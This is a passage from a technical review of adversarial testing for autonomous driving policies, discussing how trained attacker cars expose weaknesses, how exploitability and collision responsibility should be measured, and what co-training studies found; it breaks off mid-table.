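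In this early benchmark, the attacker needed an average of 470 episodes over 100 runs to settle on a strategy against the planning driver and 890 against the learned one. The trained attackers hit the planning driver after 22 seconds and the learned driver after 51. The researchers concluded that the learned driver was more resilient to direct collisions. But they interpreted the attacker's higher return against the learned driver (15,400 compared with 13,900) as a sign of weaker robustness, so the ranking depended on the measure used.

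Kuutti and colleagues objected in 2020 that this attacker had no limits on its behaviour. It drove into the tested car from behind at high speed, a collision that is hard to avoid and would be the attacker's fault on a real road. They instead used a lead car as the attacker, with the same braking limit and the same kind of reward for closeness as the front cars in their 2021 co-training study.

The study tested two car-following policies, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Both had driven for ten simulated hours without a collision behind lead cars with manually defined manoeuvres, including emergency ones. The imitation policy looked safer because its headway never fell below 1.7 seconds, while the other's fell to 1.1. But it did far worse against the trained attackers, which caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation policy and 16 with the other over 50,000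 training episodes against each.

Separate runs also produced different ways to cause a crash. In one, the lead car kept speeding up and slowing down until the follower accelerated hard towards it, and then braked fully. In another, it slowed right down, got the follower to accelerate for a long time back to high speed, and then braked. Both exploited the same flaw in the imitation follower, which kept accelerating whenever the headway exceeded two seconds, even if the car ahead was already braking. With only one run, the researchers would have seen one kind of crash and might have fixed only that.

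### Which number should a tester report?

#### Collisions during training or harm afterwards

The totals of 11,227 and 16 include every episode of the attackers' training, even the early ones when the attackers were still unskilled. An attacker that finds a very effective exploit late in training may therefore add less to a total than one that finds a mediocre exploit early.

Kuutti and colleagues trained five attackers for 2,500 episodes each under each set of speed limits. Against the imitation follower, lead cars limited to 12–30 metres per second caused an average of 800 collisions per run, but only 644 when the maximum was raised to 35. With a minimum of 17, raising the maximum from 30 to 35 lowered the average from 487 to 315. Wider limits cannot make the best response less harmful, since every old manoeuvre is still allowed. The collision totals therefore partly measure how quickly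 the attackers learned. Timbers and colleagues describe a similar result in poker, where the hand-built attacker sometimes did better with fewer kinds of bet to choose from.

The harm an attacker does on new episodes after its training ends is a better estimate of exploitability than the total harm it does during training. Training totals are still useful as proof that an exploit exists.

#### Steps to the first exploit

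The number of episodes to the first collision measures search effort rather than damage, and it is easy to misreport when some runs produce no collision. In the 2020 highway study, the average is 0.0 where no attacker ever caused a collision, which read literally would mean instant success. "None in 2,500 episodes" would be accurate. For the reinforcement learning follower under the widest speed limits, the average is 922.3. Five whole numbers can't have that average, so it apparently leaves out runs without a collision, which makes the follower look easier to exploit than it was.

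When speeds ranged from 17 to 35 metres per second, the first collision with this follower came at episode 2,451 on average, just before training ended. It is not known how those attackers would have performed after another 2,500 episodes. The low collision count is therefore good evidence that this follower was harder to exploit than the follower it was compared with, but does little to show that it was safe.

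#### The mean or the worst attacker

If two of twenty attackers cause a crash in every episode and the others cause none, the mean crash rate is 10 per cent and the highest is 100 per cent. The highest rate gives a lower bound on exploitability. The mean measures how reliably the attack method works, and a tester can lower it by adding weak attackers.

Andam and colleagues plotted the returns of five robot policies against 432 attackers. A policy that collapsed against some attackers ranked first on both mean and median return, ahead of one that never collapsed. The researchers recommend reporting the minimum return together with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return against the worst few per cent of attackers. CVaR depends less on a single extreme result than the minimum does, but the tester has to choose the percentage. For one two-legged robot, the researchers'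 method did better than an older defence when CVaR covered the worst 2 per cent of attackers or fewer, and worse when it covered more. The tester should therefore fix the percentage in advance or report CVaR over the full range of percentages.

CVaR can also be computed over episodes instead of attackers. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) computes it from a policy's episodes under a given attack. A policy that fails rarely but badly against every attacker will do poorly on CVaR over episodes but may do well on CVaR over attackers.

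#### Harm against attack budget

Plotting the harm done by the best attacker so far against training steps or the number of attackers helps show whether the search had finished, which a single number can't. If the curve is still rising at the end, more training or more attackers would probably have found more harm. A flat curve means the search has stalled, though a later run may still find something new. Gleave and colleagues used such curves to settle on 20 million training steps, after which further training brought little gain.

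The ranking of two policies may also depend on how strong the attack is. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes attacks on programs that play the board game Diplomacy. Under a quick attack, two of the programs trained by reinforcement learning were less exploitable than one trained by supervised learning. The comparison was less clear with the best attackers the researchers could find. They suspected that their method of judging positions was less accurate against the supervised program, so that program may have been more exploitable than they measured.

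The term "attack budget" has more than one meaning. Andam and colleagues use it for the largest error an attacker may add to an observation, and Fan and colleagues use it for the number of time steps at which the attacker may interfere. Both are limits on the adversary and belong to the admissible set. The benchmark by Mohan and colleagues also summarises how return changes as the allowed error grows, including on a highway driving task, but it uses standard attack formulas instead of trained attackers. Such a curve shows what happens when the adversary gets more power, but not what happens when a tester searches harder.

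### What a paper has to state

A reader can interpret a result from newly trained adversaries only if the paper gives:

- the frozen policy, including whether it acts at random and whether anything in it still adapts
- what the attacker controls, and its limits on speed, braking, position or false readings
- what the attacker observes, and whether it sees the driver's action before choosing its own
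- the attacker's reward and the measure of harm, if they differ
- the number of settings and seeds, the training steps per attacker and the range of settings searched for each policy
- how the tester chose the reported attacker, and how many new episodes the final figure comes from
- the worst result, the spread across attackers and the number of runs that found no exploit
- the harm done by the training adversary under the same conditions
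- the curve of harm against training steps or number of attackers

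## Which collisions count against the driving policy?

An adversary that may drive at any speed and in any direction can ram any other car. If a tester allows this and counts every collision, every driving policy has a crash rate of 100 per cent. Each policy's worst case then equals the game value v*, so every policy also has an exploitability of zero. Neither number separates good drivers from bad ones, so the tester has to limit what the adversary may do or leave some collisions out of the count.

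### A crash that braking prevents and one that it doesn't

Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), and the front car brakes to a stop at 7 metres per second squared. The follower reacts after 0.75 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes these reaction and braking figures from UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems and compares them with a careful and competent human driver.

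A car with speed v that brakes at a constant rate a travels v²/2a before it stops. To stop in time, the follower therefore needs a gap of at least

$$20\times0.75+\frac{20^2}{2\times6}-\frac{20^2}{2\times7}=15+33.33-28.57\approx19.8\text{ metres}.$$

With a gap of 25 metres, the follower stops about 5 metres behind the front car. If the front car has just moved over from the next lane, 15 metres ahead, and then brakes in the same way, the follower hits it unless there is room to steer around it. The front car stays within the same speed and braking limits in both cases.

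It also matters how the gap between the cars came about. A follower that crept up to within 15 metres of the car in front could have prevented the crash by staying back. A tester who checks only whether the follower could still have stopped once the front car braked will excuse tailgating.

### How limits change the result

Hard limits on speed and acceleration, like those on the front cars in the highway study, are the simplest restriction. Loosening them can only increase the best attacker's harm or leave it unchanged:

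$$\Psi_1\subseteq\Psi_2\quad\Rightarrow\quad\min_{\psi\in\Psi_2}J(\pi,\psi)\le\min_{\psi\in\Psi_1}J(\pi,\psi).$$

This holds for every policy, so v* cannot rise either. Exploitability rises if the policy's worst case falls further than v*, and falls if v* falls further.

The next table applies the stopping-distance formula to two followers, one that keeps a gap of 22 metres and one that keeps 25. Both react and brake as before.

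| Hardest braking allowed for the front car | Gap needed | Follower at 22 metres | Follower at 25 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 19.8 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 8 m/s² | 23.3 m | Crashes | Stops in time |
| 9 m/s² | 26.1 m | Crashes | Crashes |

Results from different limits can't be ranked together. Suppose one tester examines the 22-metre follower with a limit of 7, and another examines the 25-metre follower with a limit of 9. The first reports no crashes and the second reports a crash in every episode, even though the 25-metre follower is safer.

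Adding a restriction can make a trained attacker cause more crashes. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared attackers under different restrictions and averaged the crash rates of three driving policies. In a scenario with red-light running, the rate was 37 per cent when a learned estimate of the tested car's risk restricted the attacker, 75 per cent when a check of physical avoidability did, and 93 per cent under the full method, which combined both. An extra restriction can't help the best possible attacker, so the gain probably came from a better search.

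### Penalties for unusual driving

A tester can replace hard limits with a penalty, reducing the adversary's reward when it departs from a model of ordinary traffic, as in the 2026 paper on preference-guided training. The adversary may still behave very oddly if the reward for the resulting crash exceeds the penalty. The measured harm depends on the size of the penalty, so a paper has to report that too.

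Manoeuvres that are likely in real traffic can also make a collision unavoidable for the other driver. Mei and colleagues used a generator trained to predict real traffic to propose 32 future paths for the hostile vehicle in each scene. The expert driver they used as a check failed to avoid a collision on about 4 per cent of the paths (606). In some of these cases, a car in the next lane drove into the side of the tested car. Conversely, a model of ordinary traffic will penalise a car that runs a red light, even where a careful driver could have avoided the collision.

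### Could another driver have escaped?

A more direct check replays the attack with another driver in place of the tested policy. For this driver, Mei and colleagues use an expert that follows fixed rules and has access to every other vehicle's future path. It brakes for threats from the front or side and accelerates away from a car approaching from behind if the road ahead is clear. A scenario counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85 per cent of its route.

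The researchers then used direct preference optimization to retrain the generator on pairs of paths from the same scene, usually one that the expert had survived and one that it had not. This method makes the preferred path in each pair more likely. Unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, and the solvable share rose from 96.05 to 99.87 per cent. The scenes remained about as dangerous. The smallest time to collision, meaning the time left before impact if both cars carried on as they were, averaged 0.582 seconds before retraining and 0.577 after. But the same expert selected the training pairs and judged the result, so part of the improvement may be specific to that expert.

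Driving policies trained with the corrected generator crashed in 33.3 per cent of adversarial test scenes, and those trained with the uncorrected one in 35.8 per cent. In normal traffic, the rates were 14.8 and 16.0 per cent. These reductions are modest, given standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points between training runs.

The expert check can be wrong in both directions. The expert knows the future, so it can escape attacks that no real driver would anticipate. But it follows its planned lane without swerving, so it also fails in some scenes that a better driver would survive.

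In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such hindsight matters. Under their definition, an escape can begin no sooner than 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable, and being struck from behind doesn't count as a failure. Because their software finds the escape with full knowledge of the attacker's path, they also tried a car that simply braked in its lane without that knowledge. It avoided a collision in all 284 scenarios that had passed their other checks. None required braking harder than 2.0 metres per second squared, a third of what the follower in the example can manage, so these attacks were far from the limit of what a driver can survive.

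The same idea can restrict the adversary while it attacks. *SaFeR* (2026) describes a generator designed to keep the traffic in situations where the tested car could still avoid a collision.

Whether a collision counts against the policy depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. Ruan and colleagues calculate the physical limit for a driver who reacts instantly, because the usual safe-distance rules would discard near-crashes that a driver could still escape. Under this assumption, the two cars in the example need a gap of only 4.8 metres instead of 19.8, so the crash after the 15-metre cut-in becomes avoidable.

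The rule in *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) can be too lenient towards the driver. It covers only the last two seconds before impact, and counts a collision as avoidable if the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or a clear distance ahead of more than v²/(2a) plus 1.5 metres, where v is the car's speed and a is a deceleration of 6.5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, that distance is 32.3 metres. The collision would not count against a follower that started 25 metres behind, had no room at the side and never braked, even though ordinary braking would have prevented the crash. The paper treats the result as weak evidence.

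### Who is to blame?

Other rules assign fault based on how the vehicles collide. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses the nuPlan driving benchmark's rules. The tested car is at fault if it drives into a vehicle ahead, but not if it is stationary or another vehicle hits it from behind. Side contacts count only if it is changing lanes, and contacts with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users always count. These rules need no reference driver, but fault doesn't depend on whether the crash was avoidable. The follower in the example would be at fault even after the 15-metre cut-in, because it hit the car ahead.

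Excusing rear impacts can greatly change the count. In *AETHER* (2026), four driving systems drove among recorded traffic that couldn't react to them. They were not at fault in 200 collisions with vehicles. Of these, 98 per cent were rear-end collisions, and the tested car had braked hard shortly before only 6 per cent of them. When the other traffic could react, not-at-fault collisions fell by 0.28 per episode, while at-fault collisions hardly changed. Mei and colleagues' check may treat a rear-end collision differently, because their expert can sometimes accelerate out of the way.

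#### The hazard arbitration reward

In *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021) built responsibility into the attackers' reward. Attackers earned 10 points when the tested car collided with an attacker or an ordinary car. They lost 10.5 points for accelerating or braking beyond a threshold, or for changing lanes. If a crash needed even one such action, the attackers therefore lost more points than they gained, not counting a small extra reward based on distance.

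The researchers attacked four driving policies on a highway, at a merge and at a roundabout. Two policies came from value iteration, which calculates the best action for each situation in a simplified model of the road. The other two, D3QN and PPO, came from reinforcement learning. On the highway, the attackers succeeded in the following percentages of episodes:

| Driving policy | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers |
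|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 47.9 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Robust value iteration | 47.1 | 74.6 | 85.5 |
| D3QN | 13.6 | 27.8 | 58.2 |
| PPO | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

In one successful attack, two cars drove ahead of and beside the D3QN car, which tried to overtake between them and crashed. More attackers usually did more harm, as expected with a larger admissible set. The drop from 76.1 to 72.8 per cent is an exception. The third attacker could have driven much like the ordinary car it replaced, so the trained group was probably not the most harmful one possible. The two value-iteration policies were almost level with one attacker but 13 points apart with three, so the number of attackers also affected the comparison between policies.

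Liu and colleagues interpret these percentages as the rate of crashes the automated car is responsible for. But the reward accounts only for how the attackers behaved, not for whether the car could have avoided the crash.

#### Attribution with a reference driver

Regulation 157 requires automated systems to cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Xiao and colleagues turned this standard into a test called CARS. They record an adversary's path in a crash and replay it with a reference driver controlling the tested car's speed. The collision counts against the driving policy if the reference driver avoids it.

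The main reference driver is the regulation's model, which brakes gently or hard depending on the danger. In urban scenes, it would have avoided 362 of the 408 collisions that the CARS adversary caused, or 88.7 per cent. For three other attack methods, the share was between 7.3 and 44.8 per cent, although the 44.8 per cent figure is based on only about 29 collisions.

The researchers then swapped the driving policy without retraining the adversary. The attributable share of collisions hardly changed, at 87.8 per cent with one replacement and 86.0 per cent with the other. But the number of attributable collisions fell from 362 to 158 and 271. If each test had the same number of runs, the adversary caused 56 and 25 per cent fewer such collisions. The steady share therefore does not mean that the adversary remained as dangerous. The replacement policies may be safer, or the adversary may have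 adapted to the original policy. Training a new adversary against each replacement would help to decide between these explanations.

The share of preventable collisions also depends on the reference driver. A Japanese model of a careful driver avoided 79.7 per cent of the same 408 collisions, and a model based on formal safe-distance rules avoided 97.1 per cent. All three models avoided 73.8 per cent of the collisions, and all three failed in 2.2 per cent. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) likewise reports that estimates of preventability depend strongly on the driver model. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), how a tester describes a scenario in numbers also matters.

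A small detail can change whether a crash counts as preventable. In CARS, the brakes of the regulation's driver take about half a second to reach full strength. Including this delay in the stopping-distance example raises the gap needed from 19.8 to about 24.5 metres, so a crash that starts from a 22-metre gap becomes unpreventable.

The reference drivers in CARS follow the path that the tested car took and can brake but not steer, so they may fail to avoid some crashes that steering would have prevented. Xiao and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds on the share of crashes that some driver could have prevented. At a roundabout, where steering matters more, the attributable share was 57.5 per cent.

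### Strict or loose limits?

Liu and colleagues criticised an earlier attack method as too strict because it also rewarded attackers for reaching their own destinations. In their view, this ruled out many crashes for which the automated car was responsible. Their own penalty on lane changes has a similar drawback, because it discourages cut-ins that a careful driver could handle. Ruan and colleagues object to limits based on what the tested policy can survive. Such limits exclude situations that the policy cannot survive but another driver could, and these failures are the most important ones for testing to find.

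Xiao and colleagues argue that a plain collision count mixes failures of the driving system with crashes that no reasonable driver could have prevented. This is the case for being strict about which collisions count against the policy.

A loose search followed by a reference-driver check avoids some of these problems, because it can find crashes that a strict search never produces, and the tester can sort them later. But the tester has to apply the check before choosing the worst attacker. Suppose attacker A causes a crash in 90 per cent of episodes, but only 5 per cent of episodes end in an avoidable crash. Attacker B causes a crash in 30 per cent, all avoidable. A tester who picks the attacker with the most crashes and then removes the unavoidable ones will report 5 per cent, although the worst attacker's rate of avoidable crashes is at least 30 per cent. Rewarding attackers only for crashes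 that count is better still, because rewarding every crash does not steer training towards avoidable ones.

Testers can also repeat the search under several progressively looser limits, using the same limits for every policy. In the example, this would show that both followers withstand braking at 7 metres per second squared, but only the 25-metre follower withstands 8.

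## What happened when co-trained driving policies were attacked anew?

The clearest direct test in driving is a 2021 highway study in which Kuutti and colleagues froze eight versions of the follower and trained five new front cars against each. Every front car, old or new, had the same limits on speed and braking and could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, so different limits can't explain differences between the followers' results. The follower's network was tiny by current standards, with three hidden layers of 50 units, but the study compares followers trained with between zero and 50 adversaries.

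### How the followers learned

The follower was first trained to imitate the driver model built into CarMaker, a commercial driving simulator. That model tries to stay two seconds behind the car ahead. The follower's network learned to copy the model's pedal positions, which works well in traffic like the recorded examples but poorly in other traffic.

The researchers trained five front cars against this imitation policy for 2,500 episodes each, and co-training started from there. An episode lasted five minutes or until a crash. At each step, the front car received a reward of 1 divided by the headway in seconds, capped at 100. The reward was 0.5 when the follower was two seconds behind and 2 when it was half a second behind.

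The method, called Adversarially Robust Control or ARC, trains both players on a single loss, the quantity that a learning algorithm tries to reduce. Leaving out the averaging over time steps, the loss is

$$L=-\,\mathrm{Adv}(s,b)\,\log p_\psi(b\mid s)-\beta H.$$

Here p<sub>ψ</sub>(b | s) is how likely the front car is to choose acceleration b in scene s. The advantage, Adv(s, b), is how much better that choice turned out than the front car had estimated. H measures how random the front car's choices are, and the small weight β encourages the car to keep trying different accelerations. The front car minimizes L, which makes its successful choices more likely.

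The follower maximizes the same L, which is possible because the front car's network takes the follower's pedal action as an input. The researchers can therefore calculate how a small change in that action would change L. In effect, the follower is trained to choose pedal actions that make the front car less likely to repeat its successful moves. This training signal depends on how one particular network responds, and a new front car may respond differently.

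A second term keeps the follower near its original way of driving. The follower maximizes

$$L-\lambda\,\lvert a-a_{\mathrm{IL}}\rvert,$$

where a is its pedal action, a<sub>IL</sub> is the action that the original imitation policy would have taken in the same scene, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Five followers trained with 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 front cars that kept learning. Two more trained against a single front car that had stopped learning, one with the imitation term and one without. The eighth follower was the imitation policy itself.

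### Collisions with the new front cars

The table gives averages over the five front cars that attacked each follower, for 2,500 episodes each, along with results from ordinary driving in CarMaker.

| Follower | Collisions with new front cars | Episodes until first collision | Collisions in ordinary driving | Average headway in ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 800 | 245 | 0 | 1.99 s |
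| One fixed adversary, no imitation term | 0 | None occurred | 0 | 21.08 s |
| One fixed adversary | 2,490 | 3 | 55 | 3.30 s |
| One co-trained adversary | 1,150 | 16 | 0 | 2.02 s |
| 5 co-trained adversaries | 456 | 538 | 0 | 1.99 s |
| 10 co-trained adversaries | 224 | 532 | 0 | 1.99 s |
| 25 co-trained adversaries | 78 | 1,146 | 0 | 1.99 s |
| 50 co-trained adversaries | 320 | 775 | 0 | 1.99 s |

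The follower co-trained with one adversary was easier to attack than the imitation policy, which had no adversarial training. New front cars collided with it 44 per cent more often, and first did so after 16 episodes, compared with 245 for the imitation policy. In ordinary driving, though, it had no collisions, and its average headway was almost the same as the imitation policy's. The only warning sign was its shortest headway, 1.55 seconds compared with 1.74, so someone who tested it only in ordinary traffic would probably have approved it.

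The follower that trained against a fixed adversary, with the imitation term, did far worse, crashing in 2,490 of 2,500 episodes (99.6 per cent). It also crashed 55 times in ordinary driving, which would have been reason enough to reject it without testing it against a new adversary.

With 25 co-trained adversaries, collisions fell to 78, about 90 per cent fewer than with the imitation policy. The improvement must have come from something about training with several adversaries, perhaps the greater variety of attacks. This follower was no more cautious in ordinary traffic, since its average and shortest headways matched the imitation policy's to the hundredth of a second. It also had no more practice than the other co-trained followers, which all trained for 2,500 episodes. It met each of its adversaries only about 100 times, whereas the follower with a single adversary met it in every episode.

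With 50 adversaries, the follower met each one only about 50 times, and collisions rose to 320. Kuutti and colleagues suggest that this was too few to learn how to counter each one, and that using 50 adversaries might work better with a longer training run, which they didn't try.

### Zero collisions at a distance of 585 metres

The follower that trained against a fixed adversary without the imitation term had no collisions in 12,500 attack episodes. In ordinary driving it stayed an average of 585 metres, or 21 seconds, behind the car ahead. If that car slowed from 30 to 12 metres per second and the follower kept its speed, the gap would take more than half a minute to close.

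This is a real example of the policy that always waits in the three-action game. If the return counts only collisions, this follower's measured exploitability is zero. Without the imitation term, the follower also gained nothing by keeping up with traffic. At a headway of 21 seconds, the front car earns only about 0.05 per step, a tenth of what it earns at two seconds, so hanging back scores well.

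The result would probably change on a road with more lanes, because other cars could move into a gap of 585 metres. The follower would then have to keep slowing down to restore its distance, or learn to drive closer to other cars.

Adding the imitation term raised the number of collisions from zero to 2,490 against the same kind of fixed adversary. The paper reports results for only one strength of this term, so it is unclear whether an intermediate strength would have produced a follower that was both safe and useful. The paper also includes no follower trained with a learning adversary but without the term, so the excessive caution may be due to the missing term, the fixed adversary or both.

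### How much do the counts prove?

The follower could have avoided these crashes. Suppose it is two seconds behind at 30 metres per second, a gap of 60 metres, and the front car brakes at its limit of 6 metres per second squared until it reaches its minimum speed of 12 metres per second. On the most slippery road in the study, with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the follower can brake at only about 3.9 metres per second squared. If it reacts after 0.75 seconds, the gap shrinks by

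$$18\times0.75+\frac{18^2}{2\times3.9}-\frac{18^2}{2\times6}\approx28\text{ metres},$$

where 18 metres per second is the speed that both cars lose. The follower still has 32 metres to spare. A follower that crashes under these limits must have come too close, accelerated at the wrong moment or braked too late.

The collision counts are harder to interpret because, like the totals in the group's 2020 study, they include the attackers' training. A low count may only mean that the front cars found their exploits late. Against the follower co-trained with 25 adversaries, the first collision came on average almost halfway through the attackers' training. After the first collision, that follower crashed in about 6 per cent of the remaining episodes, and the imitation policy in about 35 per cent. These percentages are rough because they combine averages from different runs, but they suggest that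 late discovery explains only part of the improvement.

An average of 78 collisions is also consistent with one very effective attacker. The five front cars caused 390 collisions in total. Each could have caused a few dozen, or four could have caused almost none while the fifth learned to cause a crash in nearly every episode towards the end of training. In the second case, the follower's worst-case crash rate would be close to 100 per cent. The paper plots each front car's collision total and the shortest headway as training progressed, but does not report how often each finished front car caused a crash on new episodes.

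The new front cars used the same learning algorithm and reward as the old ones, so their training probably explored similar manoeuvres. They also seem to have lacked one input that the front cars received during co-training, the follower's pedal action. The paper refers to its basic front-car design for the test, and that design leaves this input out. A different learning method, or a front car with access to the follower's network, might have exposed more weaknesses in the follower.

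These limitations matter more for the good results than for the bad ones. The follower trained with one adversary is certainly exploitable, but the best response might harm the follower trained with 25 far more than this attack did.

The paper also reports only one follower for each number of adversaries, and the spread across new front cars doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the co-training. The steady fall from 1,150 to 78 is unlikely to be luck alone, but the rise from 78 to 320 is a single comparison that another pair of training runs might reverse. The baseline of 800 is identical to the average in the group's 2020 study of the same policy under the same speed limits, so the researchers may have reused that result instead of running the attack again.

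Two details of the simulation add some uncertainty. Co-training took place in a neural network that imitates CarMaker and runs up to 20 times faster. The ordinary-driving test used CarMaker itself, but the paper doesn't specify which simulator the new front cars used. If they trained in the imitation, some of their manoeuvres may exploit its errors. Also, lead cars in the ordinary-driving test went between 17 and 40 metres per second, so the followers' clean records there don't cover the slowest speeds the attackers could use.

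Finally, the task is one-dimensional, since the follower can speed up or slow down but can't steer, and only one other car matters. The study shows that co-training can leave serious weaknesses even in a driving problem this simple, but 25 adversaries may not be enough at a junction, where the other car can approach from several directions.

### Did other driving studies use a fresh adversary?

Many studies train a driver against an adversary and then report that the hardened driver is more robust. How much this shows about exploitability depends on which adversary the hardened driver faced in the test. In *VCAT*, for example, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained an attacking car against a frozen driver at three kinds of junction, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They then froze the attacker and trained the driver against it. The table compares their test with those in five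 other studies.

| Study | What the adversary controls | Did the hardened driver meet a fresh adversary? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Disturbances to the car's own steering and acceleration | Yes | One of four co-trained drivers is reported to stay at zero failures |
| *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* | Another car at a T-junction | No, it met the adversary it had trained with | Collisions between cars fell with one adversary and rose with another |
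| Cai and colleagues | Another car at a junction | Not stated | No crash in 89 to 97 per cent of episodes against a different kind of trained attacker |
| *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Surrounding cars on a highway | No, it met the adversaries it had trained with | Higher average reward and longer episodes |
| *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* | Errors in the car's observations | Not stated | Success in 96.0, 74.5 and 87.2 per cent of episodes as the permitted error grew |
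| *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* | Errors in the car's observations, at no more than five steps per episode | Not stated | Success in 96.3, 95.6 and 61.3 per cent of episodes as the permitted error grew |

#### The other clear case

Ma and colleagues ran their test on an empty three-lane road and counted driving off the road as a failure. The adversary could change the car's steering and acceleration by up to 20 per cent of their maximum values. They kept each trained driver fixed and trained a new adversary against it. A driver that had trained without an adversary started with no failures, but its performance dropped rapidly as the new adversary learned.

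The driver that stayed at zero failures was trained with neural fictitious self-play, a method in which each player learns a best response to the average of its opponent's past behaviour. Its training adversary also received the bonus for smaller disturbances. The two drivers trained with the standard alternating method earned about as much reward under attack as the driver with no adversarial training, although the bonus reduced failures. As in the highway study, co-training with a single adversary didn't reliably protect a driver from a new one.

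The researchers plotted about 200 iterations of attack training, compared with 4,000 of co-training. The attack broke the unprotected driver, but a longer one might also have exposed a weakness in the best driver. Because the road was empty, the test doesn't show how the best driver would handle other traffic.

#### Tests with the old adversary

At the T-junction, two cars had to cross while a third tried to disrupt them. The researchers trained one adversary mainly to cause collisions and another to drive off the road, which distracted the other cars. They then retrained the two cars with each frozen adversary in turn and tested them against that same adversary. Their collision measure ranges from 0 to 1 in each episode.

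With the off-road adversary, retraining reduced the average for collisions between cars from 0.55 to 0.08 for one car and from 0.40 to 0.07 for the other. With the collision-seeking adversary, the average rose from 0.19 to 0.26 and from 0.10 to 0.39. The cars retrained against the collision-seeking adversary therefore failed even the easier test, which used the adversary they had trained with. The researchers explain that this adversary caused collisions on purpose and that the cars usually couldn't recover from them, so the cars learned little about avoiding crashes. The researchers left retraining the adversary for future work.

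The 2025 highway paper tested its hardened driver in 100 runs against the same adversaries used in training, though on a three-lane road instead of a four-lane one. Because the adversaries weren't new, the driver's higher reward doesn't show whether it developed new weaknesses, as the follower co-trained with one adversary did.

#### Tests that leave the question open

Cai and colleagues tested their hardened driver against two other attack methods. One placed the attacking car at random. This had caused crashes in only 1 to 2 per cent of episodes before hardening, so the driver had almost no room to improve. After hardening, it avoided a crash in 97 to 99 per cent of episodes, and the small differences from before are within the reported variation.

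The other attacker, trained with the TD3 algorithm, caused crashes in 3.0, 10.8 and 6.3 per cent of episodes at the three junctions. The paper doesn't state whether this attacker trained against the hardened driver or an earlier one. If it was the hardened driver, these figures estimate what a fresh adversary can do; otherwise, they show only that old attacks no longer work well. The comparison also omits the paper's own method retrained against the hardened driver. That method caused crashes in 83.4 per cent of episodes at one junction before hardening, so it would have been a much harder test than random placement.

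The two studies of false observations are hard to classify for a different reason. In both, a learned adversary chooses a target acceleration for the car. A separate calculation then uses the car's own network to find a small error in the car's observations that pushes it towards that acceleration. This calculation adapts to whichever driving policy is under attack, even if the learned adversary is an old one, so the attack is stronger than a plain replay of old behaviour. But the learned adversary, which plans over several steps, may still be better suited to attacking a different policy.

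*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* also reports that the hardened driver succeeded in 74.5 per cent of episodes when errors could reach 0.03, but in 87.2 per cent when they could reach 0.05. Against the same driver, the strongest attack under the looser limit must be at least as harmful as the strongest under the tighter one. So either the researchers trained a separate driver for each limit, or the attack at 0.05 was weaker than it could have been. In the second case, the driver's success rate against the strongest attack at 0.05 would be at most about 74.5 per cent, apart from sampling noise.

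The same study shows that tests with simple noise are a poor substitute for a trained attacker, because small errors that barely change one action can add up over several steps. When the researchers shifted observations slightly in the direction that most changed the driver's action, the TD3 policy was the steadiest of the comparison drivers. Yet it failed in almost every episode once the learned adversary could make errors of 0.03 or more.

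In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, the hardened driver's collision rate was 4.4 per cent with errors of up to 0.05 but 38.7 per cent with errors of up to 0.07. Part of its success may come from caution. Without any attack, it averaged 11.0 metres per second, while an ordinary PPO driver averaged 13.0 and also completed every turn. The researchers then removed the limit on the number of attacks and compared the driver with a version trained under continuous attack. The original driver had fewer collisions but also a lower success rate, so more of its episodes must have ended without a crash or a completed turn. The paper doesn't state whether the continuous attacker was trained against the original driver.

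#### The search for a 2026 example

A search of preprints found no driving study from 2026 that clearly reports training a new adversary against a co-trained driver, though the search may have missed one. Recent papers do test drivers in more varied ways. Mei and colleagues use both normal and adversarial scenes, and *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) uses separate scenes and stronger attacks after fine-tuning a driver. According to *CounterPlay*, the BehaviorBench benchmark places drivers among eight kinds of frozen traffic, from rule-based cars to replayed recordings. Other papers, such as *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), test hardened drivers on scenes from rival attack methods.

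A stronger or unfamiliar attack may still miss a weakness that only the hardened driver has. The method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* fine-tunes its traffic generator against particular driving policies, and a tester could train a fresh adversary by repeating that step after the driver has stopped learning. The amount of training needed depends on the simulator and the attack. In the highway study, training the five new front cars took 12,500 episodes per follower, five times as many as the co-training.

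## Why does co-training leave openings for new adversaries?

Several of Kuutti and colleagues' follower policies looked safe after co-training but crashed hundreds of times against new front cars. At least four problems in co-training can cause this, and each would show up in a different experiment.

| Cause | How it leaves an opening | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary can't mix strategies | The driver prepares for one kind of attack, because a single adversary can't keep it guessing between several | The opening closes when the driver trains with several adversaries, or with one that picks a strategy at random before each episode, but not when it trains longer with the original kind |
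| Local equilibrium | Neither player gains from a small change, although a very different adversary would do more harm | With the driver frozen, the old adversary finds nothing better when its training continues, but a new one with random starting parameters does |
| The adversary stops exploring | It settles on a mediocre attack and no longer tries others | With the driver frozen, the old adversary finds a better attack once its actions become more random |
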